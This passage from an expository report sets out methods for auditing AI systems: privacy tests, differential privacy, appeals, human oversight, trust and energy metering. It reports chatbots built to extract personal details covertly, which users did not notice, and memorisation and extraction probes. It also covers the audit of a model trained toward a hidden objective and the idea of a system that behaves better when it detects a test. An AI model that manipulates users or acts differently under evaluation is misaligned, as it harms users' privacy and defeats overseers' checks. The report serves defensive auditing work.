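Some participants protected themselves by lying. The researchers compared some participants' answers with their recruitment-company profiles and identified 40 who had given false details, 33 of them to the direct or user-benefit version. The raw counts therefore overstate how much true information these two versions collected. A privacy questionnaire would have flagged both of them but not the sympathetic version, which collected fewer details but more truthful ones.

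A smaller experiment with 84 people had a similar result. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Power of Words*, built chatbots to obtain a specific piece of information without arousing suspicion, and the most effective version succeeded 73.3% of the time. Participants did not detect the manipulation and rated these chatbots as more empathetic and trustworthy. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), some participants were alarmed when a chatbot asked unprompted about their private lives, but many took friendly manipulation for normal chatbot behaviour.

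Zhan and colleagues also gave a separate group of 50 people a form that promised a more personal chat in return for their details. Only 24% filled in any of it, while over 90% of people revealed something to the most successful chatbots. The form said plainly that answering was optional, so part of the difference may come from that notice rather than from the conversation.

### What users believe about their chats

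To test users' beliefs about what happens to their data, researchers need the correct answers, and companies' privacy policies provide some of them. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the policies of six American developers and found that all of them train on users' chats by default and some offer no way to opt out.

Many users don't know that companies can use their data to improve a model. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the United Kingdom who used chatbots at least weekly in mid-2024. Of these, 53.8% did not know this, and another 10.5% believed that companies did not do it. When asked whether they could opt out, 76.5% were unsure. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* from June 2026 suggests that little has changed, as 53% did not know or were not sure that companies train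 on chats. CyberInsider reports that the survey covered 1,944 American adults and that DuckDuckGo markets itself as a more private way to use chatbots, which gives the company an interest in the result.

Interviews reveal more specific mistakes:

- Some women in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) thought that typing "Delete" would remove their data. Even explicitly asking ChatGPT to forget something does not remove it, according to *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026).
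- Some users in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) believed that a chatbot remembers things only within a single conversation.
- Seven of the 21 people in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) thought that American health-privacy law protected what they told a chatbot about their mental health. It usually doesn't.

Samples this small can't show how common a mistake is, but researchers can use them to choose the wrong answers to offer in a larger survey. The survey questions should describe specific situations, because the rules can be surprising. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You*, reports that with at least two providers, a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down click overrides a user's opt-out for the whole conversation. Another provider extends storage from 30 days to five years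 if the user agrees to let it train on their data. Researchers could ask, for example, "You have opted out of training and then click thumbs-up on a reply. Can the company train on this conversation?"

Scoring users' answers against a privacy policy tests only whether they know what the company has promised. A user could answer every question correctly and still be wrong about what happens to her data if the company doesn't keep those promises.

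### Two chatbots with identical replies

Suppose two companies offer chatbots that give identical replies, and both promise to delete every conversation when it ends. One keeps its promise, while the other stores the conversations and sells them to a data broker. If the buyer does nothing that reaches the participants, then by the indistinguishability test a user study cannot detect the sale, just as it cannot detect the city's overdue transcripts.

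Researchers could catch some companies that carelessly sell users' conversations by giving each participant a new email address to mention only to the chatbot, then checking whether anyone writes to it. But a buyer who uses the conversations to train a model or set insurance prices may never write. Researchers can also record what a user's browser sends out. PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* describes a University of California study in which three of 20 chatbot services sent the text of conversations to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that records how visitors use a website. This method can't detect data a company later sends from its own servers.

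Chatbots sometimes reveal personal facts from deleted chats. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested five commercial assistants in June and July 2026. The researchers told them 83 personal facts about each of two invented people, choosing unusual facts that an assistant would be unlikely to guess. They later deleted all chats and stored memories, waited 48 hours and asked about each fact. When the facts had come up in ordinary conversation, ChatGPT still revealed them in 26.7% of its answers, Copilot in 23.8%, Replika in 13.4% and Claude in 0.6%.

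Gemini revealed nothing when asked directly, but indirect prompts drew out facts in 2.9% of its answers. The audit covered only free accounts, and the companies may have changed their systems since. Even if no prompt had worked, the company could still have a copy of the data that its chatbot never uses. Ruling that out requires other evidence, such as on-site inspection or hardware that can attest which program handled the data.

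### Finding personal data in a trained model

If a company trains a model on people's chats, the model may provide evidence of it. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data. It relies on models' tendency to predict their training text more accurately than similar text they weren't trained on.

1. Collect some records that were in the training data and similar ones that were not.
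2. Measure how well the model predicts each record.
3. Choose a cut-off, and classify records that the model predicts better than this as training data.
4. Compare how often the method flags records that were in the training data with how often it flags the others.

If the method flags 60% of the records in the training data and 20% of the records outside it, the model has probably retained something about the records it was trained on. But the two groups have to be otherwise alike. If the records outside the training data are all newer, the method may only be detecting their age. Testers can avoid this by writing invented records and choosing at random which ones to include. They could also test a company's promise not to train on chats by typing a random half of the records into its chatbot and then testing its next model. If the method flagged more of the typed records than the others,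 that would be strong evidence that the company broke its promise. Finding no difference would be only weak evidence that the company kept its promise, since a few sentences may leave no detectable trace in a large model.

Extraction goes further and recovers the text itself. Testers give the model the beginning of a record and see whether it supplies the rest, or generate a large amount of text and search it for matches with the training data. They need a match because a model can also invent a realistic telephone number. Zhan and colleagues cite one study in which GPT-2 output real names and telephone numbers, and another in which 16.9% of a set of outputs contained memorised personal information. A failed extraction doesn't rule out memorisation, because other prompts might still work.

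### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect what a program produces. Let *M* be a program that makes some random choices, and let *A* and *B* be two datasets that differ only in one person's record. The program is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *R*,

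*P*(*M*(*A*) is in *R*) ≤ exp(ε) × *P*(*M*(*B*) is in *R*)

Here exp(ε) is 2.718 to the power of ε (epsilon), and a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

Suppose a city wants to know how many residents are behind on their rent. Each resident secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A resident who is behind says "yes" with probability 0.75, and one who isn't says it with probability 0.25. Either answer is at most three times as likely from one kind of resident as from the other, so exp(ε) is 3 and ε is about 1.1. Nobody can tell from a single "yes" whether a resident owes rent, but the city can still estimate how many do. If 35% say "yes", about 20% are behind.

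The last column of the table shows how sure an observer can become of a fact about someone's record after seeing the result, if they were 50% sure before.

| ε | exp(ε) | Greatest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1.1 | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

A company that advertises differential privacy with an ε of 8 guarantees very little, although real attacks may reveal much less than the guarantee allows.

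Auditors can test a claimed ε without knowing how the program works. Suppose they train a small model 500 times with an invented record and 500 times without it, then use membership inference to guess which models had the record. They guess "included" for 90 of the first 500 models and 5 of the others, or 18% and 1%. The ratio of these rates is 18, which would require an ε of at least 2.9. Allowing for chance, the true rates might be as close as about 15% and 2.3%, so the auditors can be confident only that ε is at least 1.8, which is still enough to refute a claim that ε is 1.

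Passing an audit doesn't confirm a claim that ε is 3, because a better method might more often distinguish models trained with a person's record from models trained without it. Differential privacy also covers every dataset and every possible result, and auditors can try only a few. For example, a program that publishes its entire training data once in a million runs has no finite ε, because it can publish someone's record only if that record was in the data. Yet 1,000 test runs would have a 99.9% chance of showing nothing wrong.

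A proof can cover all these cases because it is based on the steps of the algorithm. For the rent survey, the proof is the calculation above, and it holds however cleverly someone analyses the answers. To get a similar guarantee for a language model, developers limit how much each record can change the model at each step of training, add random noise, and calculate the total privacy loss over all the steps.

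These proofs usually allow a small extra probability, δ (delta), added to the right-hand side of the formula. A δ of one in a million would permit a program that publishes everything once in a million runs, so a regulator should ask for δ as well as ε. It should also ask whether the guarantee protects a single message or everything a person has written, because someone who sends hundreds of messages may get much less protection from a guarantee that covers each message separately.

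Testing is still useful after a proof, because programmers make mistakes. If auditors find that ε must be larger than the company claims, either the proof or the code is wrong. But even with a correct proof and flawless code, the guarantee covers only what the model reveals, so the company could still sell the original conversations.

### Privacy as appropriate flow

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that fit the norms of the setting where people shared it. A patient expects her doctor to send test results to a specialist but not to her employer. Under this theory, called contextual integrity, storing a conversation violates privacy only if it breaks those norms. A violation statement must therefore specify the kind of information, whom it is about, who sends it to whom, and under what conditions. Users are a good source of evidence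 about these norms.

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 American ChatGPT users to judge how appropriate it was to share their conversations in 30 short scenarios each. The researchers randomly varied seven features, including the recipient, the purpose and whether the user had consented. Participants judged sharing less appropriate when users had not been told about it, or when the data was not anonymised or still contained identifying details. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or an insurance company, or whether the purpose was research or advertising.

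This seems to count against Nissenbaum's view that the recipient matters. But even the features that mattered had small effects. Not telling users lowered the rating by about 4 points out of 100, and leaving in identifying details lowered it by 2. Sharing with a hospital still scored only about 41, below the neutral point of 50, when users were asked for consent and the data was anonymised and stripped of identifying details. People may have objected to any sharing, or stopped reading closely after a dozen similar scenarios.

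People can notice some breaches of these norms. Jarin and colleagues had Gemini send emails in response to prompts designed to expose leaks, and in 31.9% of cases it disclosed the stored personal detail they were testing for. The recipient of such an email could report the leak. But if a company sells conversations to a broker, the user and everyone she knows may never find out, so her answers to a survey about norms would be the same whether or not the company had sold her conversations.

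Norms can also change because of what companies do. If people come to assume that every chatbot company sells their conversations, they may start to rate selling them as normal. A regulator that relied only on surveys might then relax its standard because companies had been violating it for years.

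## Responsibility, trust, dignity, solidarity and sustainability

A company that breaks a privacy promise should have to answer for it. Whether anyone does depends mostly on the institution, including its contracts, staff and records. But researchers can test with people whether someone who gets a wrong decision can have it corrected, and whether the employee who checks the system catches its mistakes.

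| Principle | Violation statement | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | People who get a wrong decision can't find out whom to complain to, or complain and get no correction | Plant errors in records and count how many participants get them corrected | Participants notice a missing complaints route, but the correction rate is visible only in the study's data |
| Responsibility | The human overseer lets the system's errors through | Give overseers cases with known answers, including some wrong advice | Visible only in the study's data |
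| Responsibility | Nobody in the company has the duty and authority to fix the system | Read its contracts, job descriptions and minutes | Mostly hidden |
| Trust | Users trust the system as much when it is often wrong as when it is usually right | Randomly assign versions that differ in accuracy, and compare trust | Visible only in the study's data |
| Dignity | The system treats people as less than fully human | Ask people whether they feel demeaned | Visible to participants if disrespect has to be felt, otherwise sometimes hidden |
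| Solidarity | The system leaves a society more divided, or its workers less secure | Compare whole towns or regions over time | Beyond nearly every user study |
| Sustainability | The system uses more energy or water, or causes more emissions, than its maker promised | Meter the data centre | Hidden |

### Getting a wrong decision corrected

Suppose a lender's software refuses a woman a loan because its records show a debt that she has already repaid. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes five points at which her challenge could fail. She may never learn the reason for the refusal. She may learn it but have no way to check it. She may have proof of the mistake but nowhere to send it. If she can appeal, the reviewers may follow no clear standard. Finally, the lender may admit the mistake but not correct the record.

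With the lender's cooperation, researchers can extend the test of appeals from the section on fairness to cover these points. They invent applicants, plant an error in half of the records, and give each participant one applicant's papers and refusal letter. The participant then tries to get the right decision. False information about the applicant is a good error to plant, because correcting it has a clear result. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) lists such information as one kind of evidence that can justify changing a decision. It also lists disagreement between equally good models, but that would make a poor test, because nobody could say beforehand which decision was right.

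Here are invented results for 100 participants whose records contained an error.

| Step | Participants who got this far |
|---|---|
| Understood the reason for the refusal | 85 |
| Found the error | 60 |
| Lodged an appeal | 40 |
| Received a reply | 36 |
| Got the refusal reversed | 18 |

The lender could truthfully say that it answered 90% of appeals and reversed half of the refusals it reviewed, even though 82 of the 100 wrong refusals stood. If participants without a planted error win their appeals just as often, the lender is probably granting appeals without checking them.

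The lender's own statistics would leave out everyone who never appealed. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites a survey of people who had posts removed by social media platforms, of whom 230 had appealed and 245 had not. Some of the 245 did not know how to appeal, and others expected no reply.

A study can also make it look easier to appeal a decision than it is. For *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (2025), Yurrita Semperena interviewed people who had rented out their homes, using a letter about a suspected illegal holiday rental. A few said they would not have read the information sheet that came with it if the interview hadn't required it, and some became concerned about the system because of the sheet. All the interviewees had university degrees. Researchers should therefore also recruit people with less education, and let participants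 deal with the letter at home. The same thesis contains the loan experiment mentioned in the section on fairness, which measured how fair people thought the procedure was, not whether appeals correct mistakes.

Court cases provide some evidence about what makes a challenge to an algorithmic decision succeed. Stewart collected 168 such cases, of which 120 had been resolved. People who obtained evidence about how the system had behaved won 101 of 109 cases, while those who obtained none won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that this gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court. The coding may also widen the gap, because people counted as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and such people probably had stronger cases anyway. Stewart proposes letting people resubmit their details with changes to see whether the decision changes. Researchers could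 get better evidence from a randomized trial that gives this option to half of the participants.

Institutions can also resist challenges. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 disputes and found institutions denying responsibility, restricting how people could complain, and delaying. Even regulators can fail to get a remedy. The face-recognition company Clearview AI, which has no office or assets in the EU, did not comply with European privacy fines. The researchers chose well-documented disputes, so their sample can't show how common these tactics are. Even so, a test of appeals should last long enough to distinguish a slow reply from no reply, and researchers should check the record again after the institution says it has been corrected.

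### Catching the system's errors

Many companies have a person check what their AI recommends. In one survey, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that just including a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes and shouldn't become a way to deflect accountability.

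An auditor could use a checklist to check, for example, whether the overseer has had training and has a stop button. A checklist is cheap, but an overseer can have both and still miss every error. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with experiments that measure whether overseers detect errors and override them. Experiments cost much more, and a company may have to repeat them when its system or staff change. The section on current laws covers the legal duties.

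Such an experiment can treat oversight as a signal detection task, as *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) does for inaccurate and unfair output. Researchers collect cases with known answers and mix wrong advice in with right advice. The hit rate is the share of wrong advice that the overseer overrides, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right advice that she overrides.

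Suppose an AI recommends approving or refusing 200 loans and is wrong about 20 of them.

| | Wrong advice overridden (of 20) | Right advice overridden (of 180) | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Anna | 15 (75%) | 9 (5%) | 14 |
| Ben | 15 (75%) | 90 (50%) | 95 |

Anna and Ben have the same hit rate, but Anna improves on the AI and Ben makes the decisions far worse. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that scoring only hits rewards people for being suspicious. It proposes including true but surprising statements alongside the errors and also scoring false alarms.

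Researchers can combine the two rates into one measure of how well an overseer distinguishes wrong advice from right advice:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve. Anna scores about 2.3 and Ben about 0.7. Someone who overrides advice at random scores zero. If an overseer catches every error, *z* is infinite, so researchers usually add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, which turns 20 out of 20 into 20.5 out of 21.

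Whether an overseer helps also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If *e* is the AI's error rate, the overseer reduces the number of wrong decisions only if

false-alarm rate × (1 − *e*) < hit rate × *e*

If an overseer has a hit rate of 75% and the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the overseer's false-alarm rate has to stay below 8.3% for them to prevent more mistakes than they cause. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, the limit falls to about 0.8%. An overseer who was useful can therefore do more harm than good after the AI improves. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a lender might reasonably accept several false alarms to prevent one ruinous loan.

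As with any planted violation, the errors used to test overseers should resemble real ones. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained people 12 pairs of faces each. Nine of the pairs were false matches by commercial face-recognition software, and three were true matches. Reviewers caught about 91% of the false matches made at a lenient setting, but only 79% of those made at a strict one. Stricter settings leave fewer false matches, but the people in them look more alike. A company that tested its overseers with easy errors would overestimate how well they do on difficult ones.

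The reviewers also rejected a third of the true matches, if "not sure" counts as a rejection. That rate may be unusually high, because the researchers chose the least similar true matches and three-quarters of the pairs were false. In ordinary work nearly all the advice is right, and overseers may pay less attention. Edakoth and colleagues also didn't show reviewers the software's decisions, so their study didn't measure how readily people disagree with an AI.

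### Screening job applicants with a biased AI

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether human review removes an AI's racial bias. In this University of Washington experiment, 528 people screened applicants for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job, they had four minutes to choose three of five men to interview. Two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men were equally well qualified, and the fifth man was unqualified. The CVs signalled race through names and memberships such as "Asian Student Union".

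Participants first chose candidates without AI. They then got neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The researchers simulated the AI to control the bias, and based the moderate level on how three real language models had ranked CVs. Participants who chose three qualified men had to favour one group by two to one. The table shows the estimated probability that they favoured the white candidates.

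| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favoured non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Human review removed almost none of the moderate bias, since participants favoured each group about as often as the AI did. Even when the AI recommended only one group, participants followed its recommendations about 90% of the time for high-status jobs.

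One could fairly object to calling this a failure of oversight, because the four qualified candidates were equally good. Following the AI was a reasonable way to choose between them, and no participant had to reject a better candidate to do so. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would accept a clearly worse candidate on an AI's advice, but it does show how decisions that look reasonable individually can add up to discrimination. No single recommendation was an error that an overseer could catch, and each participant saw only one set of recommendations at each level of bias. A hit rate would not have revealed the problem, which appeared only when the researchers compared choices across participants.

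Most participants had little experience of hiring, and professionals might do better, but a European Commission study suggests that professional experience isn't enough. In EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were just as likely to follow an AI that was not programmed for fairness as one that was.

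According to the University of Washington's announcement, bias dropped by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations. This is weak evidence that the test reduces bias, because none of the individual comparisons behind the figure was statistically significant. Employers that rely on such a test should check whether it changes their recruiters' decisions.

### Trust that follows performance

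An AI can influence people who don't trust it. In the hiring experiment, participants who rated the recommendations as poor still changed their choices. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates than they were without AI. A survey of their trust would have suggested that they were well protected against the AI's bias.

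Trust is a user's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the system. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) found that research papers often use the two words interchangeably. High trust is not evidence that a system complies with any principle, because people may trust a bad system as much as a good one, as they did with the sympathetic chatbot that secretly collected their personal details. As Benk and colleagues point out, users judge what they can't observe by other cues, so a well-written privacy page can increase trust in a careless company.

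It makes more sense to measure whether users' trust matches how well the system performs. People who trust a system too much use it where it is unsafe, and those who trust it too little ignore it when it would help. Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice and is right in 80 of 100 cases.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 18 | 6 |
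| All advice followed (of 100) | 94 | 78 |
| Right final decisions (of 100) | 78 | 86 |

Group A relies on the AI more and would probably report more trust, but Group B makes better decisions because it mostly ignores the wrong advice. To test whether reported trust depends on the AI's accuracy, researchers can randomly assign people to versions that are right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, let them see some results, and ask how much they trust the AI. If the ratings are the same for all three versions, people's trust is not based on accuracy.

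Researchers can also use this to check the common claim that explanations build trust. Of the 172 papers that Duenser and Douglas reviewed, 108 discussed trust in connection with transparency, and many assumed that transparency increases trust. The experimental evidence is mixed. If a vendor's explanations did increase trust, the vendor would still have to show that they increased it more where the system was right. Otherwise, the explanations may only make people easier to mislead.

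People can adjust their trust only in response to what they find out. Users can't check for themselves how a company handles their data, so their trust in that handling can be well founded only if someone else has checked it.

### Does disrespect have to be felt?

Suppose a man uses an AI to make sexual images of a colleague and shows them to his friends, and she never finds out. Whether this violates her dignity depends on what dignity is.

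On one view, a violation of dignity is an experience of humiliation or contempt, so researchers can detect it with questionnaires. Rismani and colleagues describe dehumanisation scales, which ask users whether they felt like an object or less than fully human when they dealt with an AI. This view respects people's own judgement. A man who needs help with washing may prefer a robot to a nurse, even if his children find the idea degrading, and it would be patronising to overrule him. As with ratings of fairness, researchers should compare people who got the same result.

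On the other view, the man wronged his colleague even if she never learns of it. Immanuel Kant held that people have a worth that forbids others to treat them merely as a means, and this rule applies however they feel about their treatment. People can also get used to contempt. A warehouse worker may stop minding after a year that software times her toilet visits, but this hardly makes the practice respectful. The philosopher Avishai Margalit argues that humiliation requires a sound reason to consider one's self-respect injured, and someone can have such a reason without feeling humiliated.

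If this second view is right, a system can score well on a dehumanisation scale and still demean people. The colleague would not be in the sample, because she never used the AI. Researchers could describe the treatment to other people and ask whether it is demeaning, but they would learn only what those people think. A company can avoid some of this dispute by naming specific acts that its system must never perform, such as making sexual images of real people without their consent. Testers can then ask the system to do these things and see whether it refuses, without participants.

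### Why individual effects don't add up to solidarity

Solidarity concerns how a society holds together, including whether it shares the benefits of AI and supports workers who lose their jobs. Even well-conducted studies of individuals can lead to wrong conclusions about solidarity.

Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs, and a randomly chosen 50 of them get an AI that improves their applications. Seven people with the AI get a job, compared with three without it. The trial correctly shows that the AI more than doubled a person's chances. But if all 100 people used it, adding up the individual effects would predict 14 hires, even though there are still only ten jobs.

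Researchers can sometimes measure a programme's effects on people outside it by randomizing whole places. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), the economists Crépon, Duflo and colleagues studied a French programme that helped educated young people find work. In each of 235 local labour markets, they randomly set the share of jobseekers offered help. Jobseekers who were offered help were more likely to find stable jobs at first, but partly at the expense of those who weren't. A trial within a single town would have overstated the benefit.

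The same design could work for an AI service that a government introduces town by town. It won't work for a chatbot that is already available everywhere, or for effects on national politics, because there is no comparable country without the chatbot. The people harmed may also not be users. For example, a translation app's customers could all be delighted with it while translators lose their income, and a study of customers would not measure that loss.

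Existing measures barely address these questions. Rismani and colleagues classified 205 of their 791 measures as signs of harm to society as a whole, but all of these concerned damage to the environment or people's lack of information about a system. None concerned economic, cultural or political harm. Employment statistics, tax records and population surveys are better sources of evidence, although other changes in society make it hard to tell which effects are due to AI.

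### Metering energy, water and emissions

A user study would not distinguish a chatbot that runs on coal power from one that runs on wind if both gave the same answers at the same speed. Asking people about sustainability shows only how much they care about it. Benk and colleagues surveyed 379 users, who rated it the least important of 13 standards.

Measuring an AI service's environmental impact requires meters in the data centre. The basic calculation divides the energy the service uses by the number of prompts it answers. Multiplying the energy per prompt by the emissions per unit of electricity gives the emissions per prompt, and multiplying it by the cooling water needed per unit of electricity gives the water use per prompt.

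In August 2025, Google published one of the most detailed figures, in *Measuring the Environmental Impact of Delivering AI at Google Scale*. In May of that year, the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of energy and 0.26 millilitres of water, and caused emissions equivalent to 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide. A million such prompts would use 240 kilowatt-hours, less than a tenth of what a typical British household uses in a year.

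The figure depends heavily on what Google counted. It included the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory that support them, idle machines kept ready in case demand rises, and overheads such as cooling. Counting only the active AI chips would have given 0.10 watt-hours. Google left out the energy used to train the models and the water used by power stations, and it lowered its emissions figure to account for the clean energy it buys. The median is also a poor guide to the most demanding prompts. The figure covers only text and Google's models from 2025, so a company can't use it for a newer model or another provider's.

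A violation statement about sustainability has to specify these boundaries and whether the limit applies to each prompt or to the whole service. If a company halves the energy per prompt but its users send three times as many prompts, its total consumption rises by half. The company could therefore break a promise about total emissions while keeping one about efficiency, and an auditor would need both the meter readings and the number of prompts to check both.

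## Choosing evidence for what a user study cannot show

Most violations that a user study misses leave evidence elsewhere. For example, a meter in the data centre can show how much energy a chatbot uses, which a survey of users can't. Where a violation happens largely determines which evidence can show it and what access an auditor needs.

| Where the violation lies | Evidence | Access the auditor needs |
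|---|---|---|
| In differences between people | Outcome statistics and paired tests | Decisions sorted by group, or just an account for sending test cases |
| Inside the system | Experiments on the model | The model's internal calculations, and ideally its training data |
| In the handling of data | Code inspection, hardware attestation and proofs | The code, the servers and a list of every place that stores data |
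| In the organisation's conduct | Records, interviews, inspection and whistleblowers | Files and staff that the organisation did not select |
| In rare or slow harm | Incident reports and monitoring after release | Reports from several sources, and the total amount of use |

### Differences between people

Outcome statistics, which compare what happened to real people in each group, can disagree with paired tests. Suppose paired tests of the city's chatbot find no gap between fluent and broken English, but housing officers find that it wrongly discouraged residents who wrote in broken English twice as often as fluent writers. The difference may arise because these residents have more complicated tenancies. The bias may also depend on something the test messages lacked, such as misspelled street names. Or the chatbot may detect test messages and handle them better, as Volkswagen's diesel cars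 detected official emissions tests and polluted less during them.

An auditor can separate these explanations by rewriting real enquiries in fluent English, without changing the facts, and sending both versions to the chatbot. This requires the city's transcripts, whereas ordinary paired tests require only access to the public chatbot.

Outcome statistics are falsely reassuring when the records leave people out. If the chatbot told 5,000 residents that they did not qualify and officers reviewed 300 of those cases, equal error rates among the 300 are little evidence about the other 4,700. Many of them may have believed the chatbot and given up. An auditor can spot this by comparing the two totals.

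### Inside the system

To look for a hidden factor that never changes an output, auditors need the model's internal calculations. A language model converts its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in many steps. Auditors could test whether the chatbot relies on a resident's postcode as follows:

1. Run many households through the model, each with two different postcodes, and record the activations.
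2. Train a small program, called a probe, to tell from the activations which postcode the model received.
3. Rerun a household with one postcode, but replace the activations that carry it with those from the other run.
4. Check whether the answer changes, or the probability the model gives to each possible answer.

If the probe succeeds, the model encodes the postcode but may not use it. A change in the fourth step is evidence that the model uses it. If a resident's income alone would lead to the same answer, auditors may also have to block the information about income to see any effect from the postcode.

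When an audit finds no violation, that may only mean the auditors' tools are poor. Planting a violation and checking whether the auditors find it can reveal this. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. The successful teams had access to the training data as well as the model's internals, so the exercise doesn't show that they needed the internals.

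Auditors can also examine a model too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Other risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo Research carries out external evaluations, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound.

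### The handling of data

An auditor can read the chatbot's code to check that it deletes transcripts after 90 days, but the city may be running different code. Hardware attestation can detect this. A chip calculates a fingerprint of the program it is about to run and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The resident's device sends her message only if this fingerprint matches that of the code the auditor read.

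Attestation shows which program received the message, but not whether that program is harmless, so it is worth little unless someone independent has read the code. People with physical access to a computer can also sometimes defeat the protection, and the company under suspicion often owns the computer.

A company can use cryptography to prove, without revealing the data, that a particular program produced an output, although the proof takes far more computing than producing the output did. Neither this kind of proof nor differential privacy can show that no other copy of a transcript exists, because both guarantees would still hold if someone had saved a copy on another disk.

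The city can make its promise easier to check by encrypting each transcript with a separate key and having an outside body destroy that key after 90 days. Every encrypted copy then becomes unreadable. Auditors still have to check that nobody saved the keys or the original text. They can plant transcripts about invented residents and search for them on day 91 in the main database, the backups and the supplier's systems. A search that finds nothing gives false assurance if the list of systems is incomplete. Network traffic to a computer that isn't on the list is one sign that it is incomplete.

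### The organisation's conduct

For its review of Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. The documents are usually the hardest to tailor to an auditor, because staff wrote them for another purpose. Written answers let a company choose its words. Interviewers can ask follow-up questions, but managers may decide whom they meet. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes similar evidence for a later report, including five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

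An auditor who wants to know whether the city reads appeals should pick 50 at random from the log and ask for the files, instead of accepting 50 that the city picked. She can then ask the officers about particular cases. If they can all recite the procedure but nobody remembers changing a decision, they may not be following it.

Whistleblowers can reveal things an auditor would not have known to ask about, but only if they can speak without losing their jobs. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the way the company handled the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts. OpenAI said the researchers had broken rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns, according to the Associated Press's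 *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Whoever is right, silence from the remaining staff is now harder to interpret. If a reporting line receives no reports for years, the reason may be good conduct or fear, and anonymous surveys and interviews with former employees can help an auditor tell which.

### Rare and slow harm

Records of real use can cover far more cases than any trial. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, analysed more than 270 million miles its cars had driven by June 2026. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), the company found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance.

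Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable, because people drive on different roads, at different hours and in older cars than Waymo's. Outsiders can check some of the analysis, because injury crashes usually lead to police reports and insurance claims.

Even 270 million miles is too short a distance to show a modest difference in death rates. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so human driving over that distance would involve only about three deaths.

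A system with a good average can also have a specific fault that the average doesn't show. Fortune reports that California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 after several entered a construction closure. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, so a count of injury crashes would not have included these incidents.

No police report records a family that mistakenly fails to claim housing benefit, so the city has to look for such cases. It can estimate how many it misses by comparing two sources. Suppose housing officers find 40 cases of dangerous advice and an advice charity finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The officers found 12 of the charity's 30 cases, or 40%. If they find 40% of all cases, there are about 100 in total, of which 42 are on neither list. This assumes the two sources find cases independently. If the charity passes its cases to the officers, the lists will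 overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

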